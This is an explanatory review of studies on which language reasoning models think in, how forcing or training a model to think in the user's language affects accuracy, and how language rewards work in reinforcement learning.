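# Reasoning in the user's language: the accuracy cost of controlling the language of thinking traces

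## How reasoning models came to think in English and Chinese (to May 2025)

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, which researchers call a thinking trace, before it answers. The trace is often in English or Chinese, whatever language the user writes in. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a geometry problem in Japanese. The instructions, also in Japanese, tell the model to think in Japanese, but its trace begins in Chinese. A marker who looks only at the final number would give full credit for the correct answer, 113, but a Japanese reader would have to read Chinese to check the working. On competition problems of this kind, about 80% of the model's traces were in Chinese.

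Models that show their traces use special markers to separate the trace from the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's traces follow a regular order. The model defines the goal, breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim solution, then rechecks that solution, often several times, before giving a final answer. Ordinary chatbots of the time could also work step by step, but they mostly followed one approach to the end without checking it.

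### Why training leaves the language of the trace open

Developers start from a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Two kinds of further training turn it into a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate both the method and the language of example solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a program scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

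The arithmetic of the second kind matters for what follows. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a procedure in which the model writes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the trace between the right markers. The procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

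Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The formula doesn't include language, but language can still affect the result. Suppose a model attempts a Japanese question 16 times, eight times with a Chinese trace and eight times with a Japanese one. It gets six of the Chinese attempts right but only two of the Japanese. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so in either language a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +4 for the Chinese attempts and −4 for the Japanese, so the update makes the model more likely to think in Chinese.

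Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, similarly explained that traces mixed languages, while final answers mostly kept to the user's, because training signals apply to the answer and leave the steps before it unconstrained. Li, Xin and colleagues (July 2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, examined successive stages of one model's reinforcement learning and found that mixing rose as training went on. Within a group of attempts, those that mixed languages did better than those that kept to one, so the training update favoured them. They also compared models in Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics questions in Chinese. A conventional chat model switched language on 8.8% of the problems, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, on 77.4%. QwQ-32B-Preview switched on only 0.6% of the same questions in English, so it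 switched from Chinese to English far more often than the reverse.

### MGSM and the older evidence for English

Researchers had known since 2022 that working in English could help models. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) introduced MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a test that most later studies of thinking language have used. Professional translators put 250 English word problems, each needing two to eight steps, into ten other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai, Telugu and Swahili. The answers are Arabic numerals in every version, so all versions can be marked the same way.

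The models tested, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, had not been trained to reason. A few solved examples placed before the question showed them how to set out their work. Averaged over all eleven languages, PaLM solved 18.6% of the problems when it had to answer at once, 48.1% when it worked in the language of the question and 51.3% when it worked in English. It solved 55.0% when Google Translate first put the question into English. GPT-3 was weaker and gained more from English. It solved 26.4% when it worked in the question's language, 31.6% when it worked in English and 45.6% when the question was translated as well.

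The effect of working in English varied considerably by language. PaLM's score on Swahili questions rose from 35.2% to 44.4% when it worked in English instead of Swahili. On Chinese questions the choice made almost no difference, and on Thai questions the model did slightly better working in Thai (52.8%) than in English (49.6%). With 250 questions per language, gaps of two or three points mean little, and Shi and colleagues claimed only that English working was competitive or better. These solutions were also only a few lines long. Later traces were longer and freer, so the choice of language could matter much more.

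### DeepSeek-R1 and its language reward (January 2025)

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 what reasoning models could do, but OpenAI hid its traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and let outsiders read its traces.

DeepSeek trained R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

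For R1 itself the company first fine-tuned the base model on some thousands of readable solutions, and then added a language reward to the reinforcement learning:

language reward = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

This number, between 0 and 1, is added to the total reward. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct answer with 60% of its trace in the target language scores 1.6, and one with its whole trace in the target language scores 2. A wrong answer with its whole trace in the target language scores 1, the same as a correct answer reached entirely in the wrong language. The language reward can therefore compete with accuracy, and DeepSeek tested whether it did.

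In an ablation, DeepSeek trained the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the model's traces increasingly mixed languages as training went on, while the reward kept the language stable. Scores on the mathematics benchmark were comparable, but the reward slightly lowered scores on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

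This result is weak evidence that controlling language lowers accuracy in general, though later papers often cite it for that claim. It comes from one small model and two benchmarks, and the mixing DeepSeek wanted to reduce was between English and Chinese, the two languages the base model knew best. Measurements of how often the models mix languages also depend on the method. When Li and colleagues ran both models on Chinese questions, R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of them and R1, which was trained with a language reward, on 27.1%. They suggest that their results may differ from DeepSeek's because they generated text by always taking the most likely next word.

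DeepSeek then passed R1's habits on to six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning traces. These distilled models were small enough for university groups to run, and much of the research on thinking language uses them. Wang and colleagues found that the distilled models mixed languages more than the models they came from, especially when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. They suspected that the fine-tuning examples were mostly in English and Chinese, though DeepSeek had not published the breakdown.

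### Forcing the language: two studies of May 2025

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) studied the s1 models, which are multilingual Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on just 1,000 reasoning traces, all in English. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 replied in the language of the question, even when the examples in its prompt were in English. The fine-tuning made it reason and answer mainly in English.

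The models could still read the other languages. For questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces were purely English. Where another language appeared, it mostly followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues named "quote-and-think", in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and reasons about it in English. One Japanese question says that a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white. The model quotes the clause about the white fibre, works out in English that the Japanese word for "that" refers to the blue fibre, and gets 2 + 1 = 3. It then considers a different Japanese wording that would have changed the sum. Yong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works from the Japanese sentence without first translating the whole question.

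They then made the models reason in languages other than English. One method, prefix forcing, starts the trace for the model with a sentence in the requested language, here a translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out". Combined with a translated instruction and a translated "Wait" at the end of the trace, it brought at least 96% of the text into the requested language. The table gives accuracy on MGSM with English traces and with traces forced into the language of the question. The high-resource languages are English, German, Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The low-resource languages, which have less text in the training data, are Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

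| Size of s1 model | High-resource, English trace | High-resource, forced | Low-resource, English trace | Low-resource, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.9% | 84.5% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| 14 billion | 90.3% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| 32 billion | 91.2% | 90.5% | 80.8% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by one or two points in languages the model knew well and by seven to nine points in the others. Including English makes the first group's result look slightly better. MGSM was also becoming too easy to distinguish between good models in the larger languages.

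Yong and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter model on every pairing of question language and trace language. Reasoning in Swahili instead of English lowered accuracy by about 10 points on English questions (from 94.4% to 84.0%) and 15 points on Swahili questions (from 59.6% to 44.4%). But switching the questions from English to Swahili lowered accuracy by 35 points even when the trace stayed in English, so much of what looks like a failure to think in Swahili was already present when the model thought in English. The model didn't favour Chinese either, despite all the Chinese in Qwen's training, since Russian traces did marginally better than Chinese ones on Chinese questions. Swahili traces also needed about 3.5 times as much computation as French ones, probably because these models split Swahili words into many more pieces.

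*Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) called English and Chinese the "reasoning hubs" of the models it tested, because traces tend to end up in those languages whatever the input. Swahili and Telugu questions led to English traces. Japanese and Korean questions led to traces in the question's language or in a better-resourced relative such as Chinese, which fits the geometry example above. The larger models still answered in the user's language, so the trace and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases.

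They too used prefix forcing, with an opening of a word or two such as "Okay" or "Primero", on 500 competition-style mathematics problems (MATH-500) that are harder than MGSM. These are the averages for four models, two of them distilled from R1:

| Language of the question | English trace | Trace in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% |
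| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% |

Tam and colleagues summarise the loss as up to 30 points in low-resource languages. Some individual models lost more, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which lost 42.8 points in Swahili. The questions were translated with Google Translate, which may have lowered the Swahili and Telugu scores overall, but both columns use the same translations.

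Spanish and Japanese look far worse on average here than in the s1 experiment because some models lost much more accuracy than others. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1, lost 33.4 points in Spanish and 42.0 in Japanese, while QwQ-32B gained a point in Spanish and lost 2.8 in Japanese. Size probably explains some of this difference, and the amount of English and Chinese fine-tuning may too. Yong and colleagues had noticed that the R1-distilled models scored much lower than s1 in Swahili and Telugu, which they attributed to the models forgetting those languages while training on 800,000 examples. By this account, the loss in a language like Spanish depended heavily on how each model had been made, although every model lost accuracy in Swahili.

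In addition to testing mathematics, Tam and colleagues gave the models 2,000 prompts that had set off a filter for harmful content, translated into each language, and counted how often the models complied. In QwQ-32B and Qwen3, English traces raised that rate by 1 to 3.5 points for Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish prompts. For Russian prompts, English traces lowered the rate, from 16.1% with Russian traces to 11.5% on average across all four models. The average for every other language changed by a point or less. On questions about local customs, thinking in the local language raised scores by 2.9 points for Oceania and 1.0 for southern Europe, with no consistent gain elsewhere.

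Tam and colleagues concluded that thinking in the native language helps with cultural tasks, but this is a generous reading of small gains. Yong and colleagues also controlled the language of thinking on cultural questions and found only small, inconsistent improvements. The language can still change a model's answers to such questions. In April 2025, Marjanović and colleagues reported that R1 reasoned for longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese, and that its answers reflected different values in the two languages.

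## The 2025 experiment: making models think in a requested language

Because MGSM had become too easy for the best models, Qi and colleagues built a harder test. They also varied the language of the question and the language of the trace separately, as Yong and colleagues had done with one model on MGSM.

### The questions and the models

Their benchmark, XReasoning, combines three sets of questions, each in the eleven languages that MGSM covers. The competition mathematics comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. One GPQA question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell the states apart. MGSM has the easiest questions, such as how many cars are in a parking lot if there are three and two more arrive. MGSM came with professional translations, and GPT-4o-mini,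 a small OpenAI model, translated the AIME and GPQA questions from English.

According to the paper, XReasoning has 370 questions per language. The released files, in co-author Shan Chen's *XReasoning* collection on Hugging Face, contain 60 AIME and 198 GPQA questions per language. Adding MGSM's 250 would bring the total to 508. The difference hardly affects the results, because the paper scores each set separately.

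Of the six open models, four were distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two came from another family, Skywork-OR1, with 7 and 32 billion. All of them used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one), and generation was limited to 16,392 tokens. A program looked for the final answer in a marked box and compared it with the answer key. A language detector, langdetect, labelled the language of each trace. The matching rate is the share of traces labelled as being in the requested language.

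### A plain instruction and a forced first sentence

A language model writes its trace one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it:

P(trace) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

With a plain instruction, the researchers write "Please always think in Japanese", in Japanese, above the question, and the model generates the whole trace, including the first token. The instruction makes a Japanese opening more likely, but training has made certain English and Chinese openings very likely too. If, for example, the most likely Japanese opening has a probability of 40% and the most likely Chinese one 45%, greedy decoding opens the trace in Chinese every time. The model then tends to stay in Chinese, because the documents it was trained on rarely change language mid-passage.

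Prefix forcing fixes the language of the trace's first sentence. Qi and colleagues, who call the method "prompt hacking", kept the instruction and also placed a sentence in the requested language right after the marker that opens the trace. For Japanese, it was a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in Japanese". The model continues from this sentence as if it had written it, so its tendency to stay in one language favours Japanese. The model's weights don't change, and it can still switch later. Even with the prefix, 13.4% of the smallest model's AIME traces came out in another language.

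Other researchers soon used the same technique. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) used a translation of "Ok, let me think step by step", and *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) combined a prefix with a system message in the language of the trace. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) adopted the explicit wording because models may ignore an instruction alone.

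### Where the traces went without forcing

Given only the instruction, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model (Distilled-R1-32B) thought in the requested language in 46.3% of its AIME traces. This average covers all 121 pairings of question language and requested language, including some that few users would want, such as a French question with a Telugu trace. When the question was already in the requested language, the rate averaged about two thirds. It varied enormously from one language to another:

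| Language of question and request | Traces in that language | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| French | 3.3% | English 96.7% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | Chinese 80.2% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | English 75.0% |
| Thai | 41.7% | Chinese 35.7%, English 16.0% |
| German | 96.4% | English 1.7% |
| Telugu | 96.7% | English 3.3% |
| Bengali | 98.3% | English 1.7% |
| Russian | 99.8% | none above 1% |

Almost all the traces that weren't in the requested language were in English or Chinese, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the models' reasoning training data. That explains which languages the models fell back on, but not why some requests failed and others didn't. The internet has far more text in French than in Telugu, yet the model thought in Telugu when asked to and didn't do the same for French. Using a larger model doesn't seem to fix this, since the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, also thought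 in English when asked for French.

The difficulty of the question mattered as well. On MGSM the same 32-billion-parameter model followed the instruction in 94.0% of cases.

### What forcing cost

The table gives each model's results with the instruction alone and then with the forced prefix, averaged over all the pairings.

| Model | AIME matching | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
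|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| Distilled-R1-7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled-R1-14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled-R1-32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
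| Skywork-OR1-32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Out of 60 AIME questions, Distilled-R1-32B went from about 15 right to about 10, and Skywork-OR1-32B from about 27 to about 18. Accuracy was highest with English traces, even on questions in other languages, and this advantage was clearest after forcing. This suggests that the language of the trace hurts accuracy more than the inserted sentence itself does.

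The averages probably understate the loss for a trace that changes language. Many traces were already in the requested language without the prefix, including nearly all of those where English was requested. If the prefix made no difference to these traces, the whole loss came from the rest. Dividing the loss by the rise in the share of traces in the requested language gives roughly 16 points per switched trace for Distilled-R1-32B on AIME and 24 points for Skywork-OR1-32B.

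The same division makes the small losses on MGSM look less reassuring. Skywork-OR1-32B lost only 3.5 points there, but its matching rate rose only from 83.1% to 98.6%, so the loss per switched trace was about 23 points, nearly as large as on AIME. Distilled-R1-32B was the exception and gained 1.5 points on MGSM. Its matching rate rose only from 94.0% to 98.8%, so few traces changed language, and the small gain may be due to chance.

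### Whether larger models lose less

Qi and colleagues write that the drop in accuracy shrinks as models grow, but on AIME this is true only of the relative drop. The two 32-billion-parameter models each lost about a third of their correct answers, while the smaller ones lost between 44% and 52%.

Larger models did not consistently lose less when the loss is measured in percentage points. On AIME, Skywork-OR1-32B lost 15.2 points and Skywork-OR1-7B lost 14.0. Among the distilled models, the loss was 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.1 at 7 billion, 12.8 at 14 billion and 8.5 at 32 billion. The smallest model lost least because it started with only 4.8 points, so relative loss is the better measure here. Relative loss is also unreliable on GPQA, where Skywork-OR1-32B lost 26% of its score and Skywork-OR1-7B lost 12%, because the 7B model started at 26.6%, barely above chance, and had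 almost no real skill to lose.

For someone choosing a model, absolute accuracy may matter more than either comparison. Skywork-OR1-32B scored 29.6% on AIME with a forced trace, higher than any of the distilled models did even without forcing.

### Fine-tuning on 100 or 250 examples

A prefix only changes how a trace begins. Qi and colleagues also tried to teach the 7-billion-parameter distilled model to think in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. They took mathematics problems with worked solutions by the full R1 from a collection called LIMO and had GPT-4o-mini translate them. For each language, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on 100 examples and another on 250. They used a low learning rate, which keeps updates to the weights small, to try to limit how much the model forgot.

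These are the AIME results, first averaged over questions in all eleven languages and then for questions in the training language alone:

| Trace language | Examples | Matching, all questions | Accuracy, all questions | Matching, same language | Accuracy, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0 | 41.5% | 14.6% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Japanese | 100 | 76.4% | 4.9% | 93.3% | 4.4% |
| Japanese | 250 | 65.0% | 9.0% | 98.9% | 4.4% |
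| Thai | 0 | 29.1% | 18.6% | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| Thai | 100 | 99.6% | 4.6% | 100.0% | 5.6% |
| Thai | 250 | 91.9% | 8.0% | 100.0% | 6.1% |
| Telugu | 0 | 15.8% | 24.3% | 54.4% | 8.9% |
| Telugu | 100 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Telugu | 250 | 100.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 0.6% |

The most striking result is the fall from 24.3% to 0.2% in Telugu, but it isn't a fair measure of the ability that training removed. The untrained model thought in Telugu in only 15.8% of those traces, so it earned most of the 24.3% while thinking in other languages. On English questions, for example, it scored 31.7% with just 3.3% of its traces in Telugu. On Telugu questions, accuracy fell from 8.9% to zero, and even before training the model thought in another language almost half the time.

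The MGSM results separate the effect of the training from the effect of the language. Before fine-tuning, all of the model's traces on Telugu questions were in Telugu, and it answered 24.4% correctly. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, all of its traces were still in Telugu, but it answered 10.8% correctly. Since the language of the traces hadn't changed, the fine-tuning itself must have lowered accuracy. Results for other question languages confirm this. On English questions with Telugu traces, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 9.3%, though 97.3% of the traces were already in Telugu before fine-tuning.

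Thai went much better. With 250 examples, accuracy on Thai MGSM questions rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, and language matching rose from 88.5% to 99.9%. The accuracy gain amounts to ten questions, so it may not be real, but there was certainly no large loss on these easier problems.

With more examples, average AIME accuracy in Japanese also recovered, from 4.9% to 9.0%, but most of the gain came from traces that had slipped out of Japanese again. On Bengali questions, the model trained on 250 examples thought in Japanese only 1.7% of the time and scored 21.1%, while its accuracy on Japanese questions stayed at 4.4%. Qi and colleagues concluded that the trade-off persists after fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning might be needed to resolve it. However, they had tested only very light training, with at most 250 machine-translated examples per language.

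### Scores below chance

Random guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%. Four of the twelve GPQA averages above are lower than that, including the 10.5% that Distilled-R1-1.5B scored without forcing. All six fine-tuned models scored below 13% on GPQA, and the two trained on Telugu scored 3.0% and 1.6%.

Poor reasoning alone can hardly explain scores this low, because picking a letter at random every time would score about 25%. Attractive wrong options can pull a score somewhat below that, but hardly to 1.6%. Many responses must therefore have contained no answer that the marking program could read, although this is inferred from the scores, not from a count of missing answers. If the readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, a score of 3.0% would mean that at most 12% of the responses had one. Guessing scores close to zero on AIME, so the same failure could be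 common there without being visible in the scores.

Some of the accuracy lost when models were forced to think in a requested language may reflect traces that never finished, which later experiments counted directly. In this set-up, a trace that reached the limit of 16,392 tokens ended without an answer, and languages that the model splits into many small pieces reach the limit sooner. Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, found that their own models often fell into loops when generation stayed close to the most likely token, so they switched to more random sampling.

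### Translation, language detection and scope

Even professional translations can distort a multilingual test. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, checked MGSM and found errors such as a German question about how many girls were in the scouts, where the English question was about how many were not. The marking program also misread numbers written in the French style, with a dot for thousands, and didn't recognise Bengali digits. GPT-5 at first scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading the answers more accurately raised the French score to 90.0%, and correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%, compared with 99.6% in English.

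The gap between languages practically disappeared for the strongest models but remained for some weaker ones. The open model GPT OSS 20B, for example, scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. Peter and colleagues warned that large gaps might still appear on harder tests.

Translation errors are a greater concern for XReasoning, because GPT-4o-mini translated the AIME and GPQA questions, the instructions, the prefixes and the training examples. Lasbordes and colleagues reused those questions and found a few faulty translations that disadvantaged the other languages relative to English. Even a few faults can matter a lot. In a translated test of AI agents, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that translation defects affected at most 6.4% of the dataset, yet accounted for 59% of the cases that a model solved in English but never in translation. However, when *Round-Trip Translation Reveals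 What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted the mistakes of four models on a machine-translated AIME 2024, most were errors of logic or arithmetic, and misunderstandings of the text rarely made up more than a quarter.

This mainly affects comparisons between English questions and translated ones. Qi and colleagues' main result compares the same translated questions with and without a forced prefix, so a bad translation lowers both scores and is unlikely to create the difference between them. Marking errors are more worrying because forcing may change how a model writes its answer. A model made to think in Bengali may be more likely to write Bengali digits in its boxed answer, which an exact comparison with the answer key would count as wrong.

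The matching rates depend on langdetect, which can mislabel short mathematical expressions and traces that mix languages. When the request was for Chinese, it labeled between 3% and 11% of Distilled-R1-32B's traces as languages other than English or Chinese, and some of these were probably mislabeled Chinese traces. Qi and colleagues asked native speakers to check cases in which the request was for Japanese and langdetect reported Chinese, and they confirmed every one. This check supports the most surprising finding about stray traces, but it doesn't test the labels in other languages or how much of a "matching" trace was in the requested language. Such errors could move the rates by a few points, but could hardly account for a rise from 46.3% to 97.9%.

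The experiment covers only mathematics and science questions whose answers are a number or a letter. Changing the language might harm legal argument or everyday advice more or less than it harms these tasks. Qi and colleagues also assumed, without studying users, that people want the trace in their own language.

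## Where the accuracy is lost, and how far training recovers it (June 2025 to 2026)

A model that gets a Swahili question wrong may have misread it, reasoned badly in Swahili or reached its length limit before giving an answer. Studies after the XReasoning experiment tried to separate these failures. They also tested much more training than the 250 examples per language that Qi and colleagues used.

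### Misreading the question or reasoning badly about it

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models questions in nine languages and used prefix forcing to compare English traces with traces in the question's language. On 60 AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 lost 28.8 points on average when it thought in the question's language instead of English. In all nine languages, it scored no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model did on English questions. An answer counted as wrong if its trace was in the wrong language, but at least 95% of the larger model's traces were in the right language, so this rule explains little of the loss.

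The same model lost far less accuracy on MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Traces in the question's language were about as accurate as English ones in the better-resourced languages, and more accurate in Chinese and French. Barua and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to trace length, arguing that reasoning in other languages breaks down over long chains. English traces averaged about 2,900 tokens on MMLU-ProX and 11,300 on AIME. This explanation is plausible, but the tests also differ in subject and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

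Some of the long traces never reached an answer, as the very low GPQA scores in Qi and colleagues' results had suggested. Telugu traces on AIME averaged 31,100 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so most must have hit the limit or come close. In a 70-billion-parameter distilled model, endless repetition and missing answers made up 0.7% of the errors when the traces were in English and 11.3% when they were in the question's language.

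Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* that most of the gap comes from misunderstanding the question, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied models such as Qwen3-4B, which reason in English about questions asked in other languages. In one Swahili problem, the model wrote that the question was confusing and then did not account for a condition about a bad orange.

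To measure such failures, Kang and colleagues started the model's trace with a correct English translation of the question. On the easiest level of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test, this raised accuracy on Swahili questions from 29.3% to 88.0%, and the average over ten languages from 81.1% to 91.9%. On a competition-level set, Swahili rose from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% for English questions. With a correct translation, the original language made little difference to accuracy. They also built a detector for misunderstood questions. Translating only the roughly 20% it flagged raised the average on the easy questions to 88.0%, almost as high as translating all of them (89.4%).

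The two studies measure different gaps. Kang and colleagues changed the language of the question and left the trace in English, while Barua and colleagues changed the language of the trace and left the question alone. Results for the 70-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME show both gaps:

| Question | Trace | Average of nine languages | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 56.3% | 56.3% |
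| Other language | English | 52.6% | 55.3% |
| Other language | Same language as the question | 24.2% | 25.3% |

Changing the language of the question lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and changing the language of the trace lowered it by another 28.4. The second figure is inflated by Japanese, where only a quarter of the traces stayed in the intended language and the rest counted as wrong. Without Japanese, it is about 26 points. Which change matters more depends on the model and the test. For the 14-billion-parameter s1 model on MGSM, a Swahili question lowered accuracy more than a Swahili trace did. Translating the question helps someone who only wants the right answer, but it doesn't give a Swahili speaker a trace in Swahili.

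Barua and colleagues also tested whether training data in the question's language would help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 1,000 traces, either in the original English or in translation. When the models had to think in the question's language, those trained on English traces averaged 8.0% on AIME, and those trained on translations averaged 20.8%. The translated traces also improved matching, but not by enough to explain a rise that large. A considerable gap remained, since the English-trained copy scored 33.0% on English questions.

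### One model from release to reinforcement learning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, a different team from the one that studied language mixing, followed Qwen3-4B through several stages of training. They used 70 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each in every language. An attempt succeeded only if it met three conditions:

success = correct answer AND trace in the requested language AND finished

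A trace counted as being in the requested language if at least half of its sampled sentences were. It counted as unfinished if it reached 24,576 tokens or repeated itself heavily. A program detected repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The table averages the results for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

| Stage | Correct | Matching | Unfinished | All three conditions met |
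|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning, correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Or reinforcement learning with a language reward | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

The released model could solve the problems, but often not in the requested language. On average, 39.8% of its traces were in that language. The share was over 99% for Chinese and Russian and almost zero for Spanish, French and Arabic, where the model reasoned in English. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 43,218 traces, most of them machine-translated from English into these five languages. Afterward, nearly every trace matched the requested language, and the success rate doubled.

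The fine-tuning had two drawbacks, one of which was looping. On a word problem about pouring juice into four glasses, the model's Arabic trace set the problem up correctly, then repeated a single sentence 442 times until it reached the token limit. Loops like this account for most of the rise in unfinished attempts from 4.7% to 21.1%. English traces didn't have this problem, and finished slightly more often than before the fine-tuning.

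The multilingual training also lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. A control experiment suggests that fine-tuning itself, rather than the change of language, caused most of the loss. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on 9,800 traces, all in English. Its accuracy on questions in the same five languages fell by an average of 12.6 points, even though its traces were still in English when the question was in Spanish, French or Arabic. On English questions, accuracy fell by 8.8 points after multilingual training and 9.2 after English-only training.

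Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. Li and colleagues suspect that the new examples overwrote part of the extensive mathematical training Qwen3-4B had already received. About 18.5% of the source traces ended in a wrong answer, which probably contributed, but the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12.1 points even though its training data excluded wrong answers. The controls weren't exact matches, since the English-only copy was trained on fewer examples in smaller batches. Each model was also trained only once. Still, the finding fits Qi and colleagues' Telugu result on MGSM, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy without changing the language of the traces.

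### What the reward pays for

Li and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, using three rewards. In the formulas, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the trace is in the requested language.

correctness only = C

additive = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × L

gated = C × (0.7 + 0.3 × L)

| Attempt | Correctness only | Additive | Gated |
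|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, requested language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, another language | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, requested language | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, another language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive reward has the same form as DeepSeek-R1's, so it also rewards wrong answers in the right language, here by up to 0.3 each. Wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward in the recorded steps. Li and colleagues therefore switched to the gated reward after 200 steps and continued training to step 1,000.

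Gating removed the reward for wrong answers, but the test results don't show that it improved the model. The model solved 83.4% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts after the additive phase, and 81.7% after the gated one. The second phase also used shorter responses and larger batches, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward formula alone.

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated looping, but accuracy stayed about 16 points below the released model's. The overall success rate didn't rise, because attempts that used to loop now mostly ended in wrong answers. These wrong answers used fewer tokens than the loops, and the model now solved the juice problem in Arabic in 880 tokens. But a confident wrong answer may mislead a reader more than an obvious loop.

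With the correctness-only reward, the matching rate fell from 99.4% to 8.7%. Accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 60.1% for the model that kept to the requested language. Both models had the same fine-tuning and then learned from the same problems, so this difference of less than half a point comes closer to isolating the effect of language on accuracy than the 16-point fall does. The drift to English probably began because English traces finished more reliably and so were more likely to earn a reward.

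The gated model also learned to follow the language of the question more than the instruction. It thought in French when the question was in French, but when the question was in English and the instruction was to think in French, it complied in only 2.5% of its traces.

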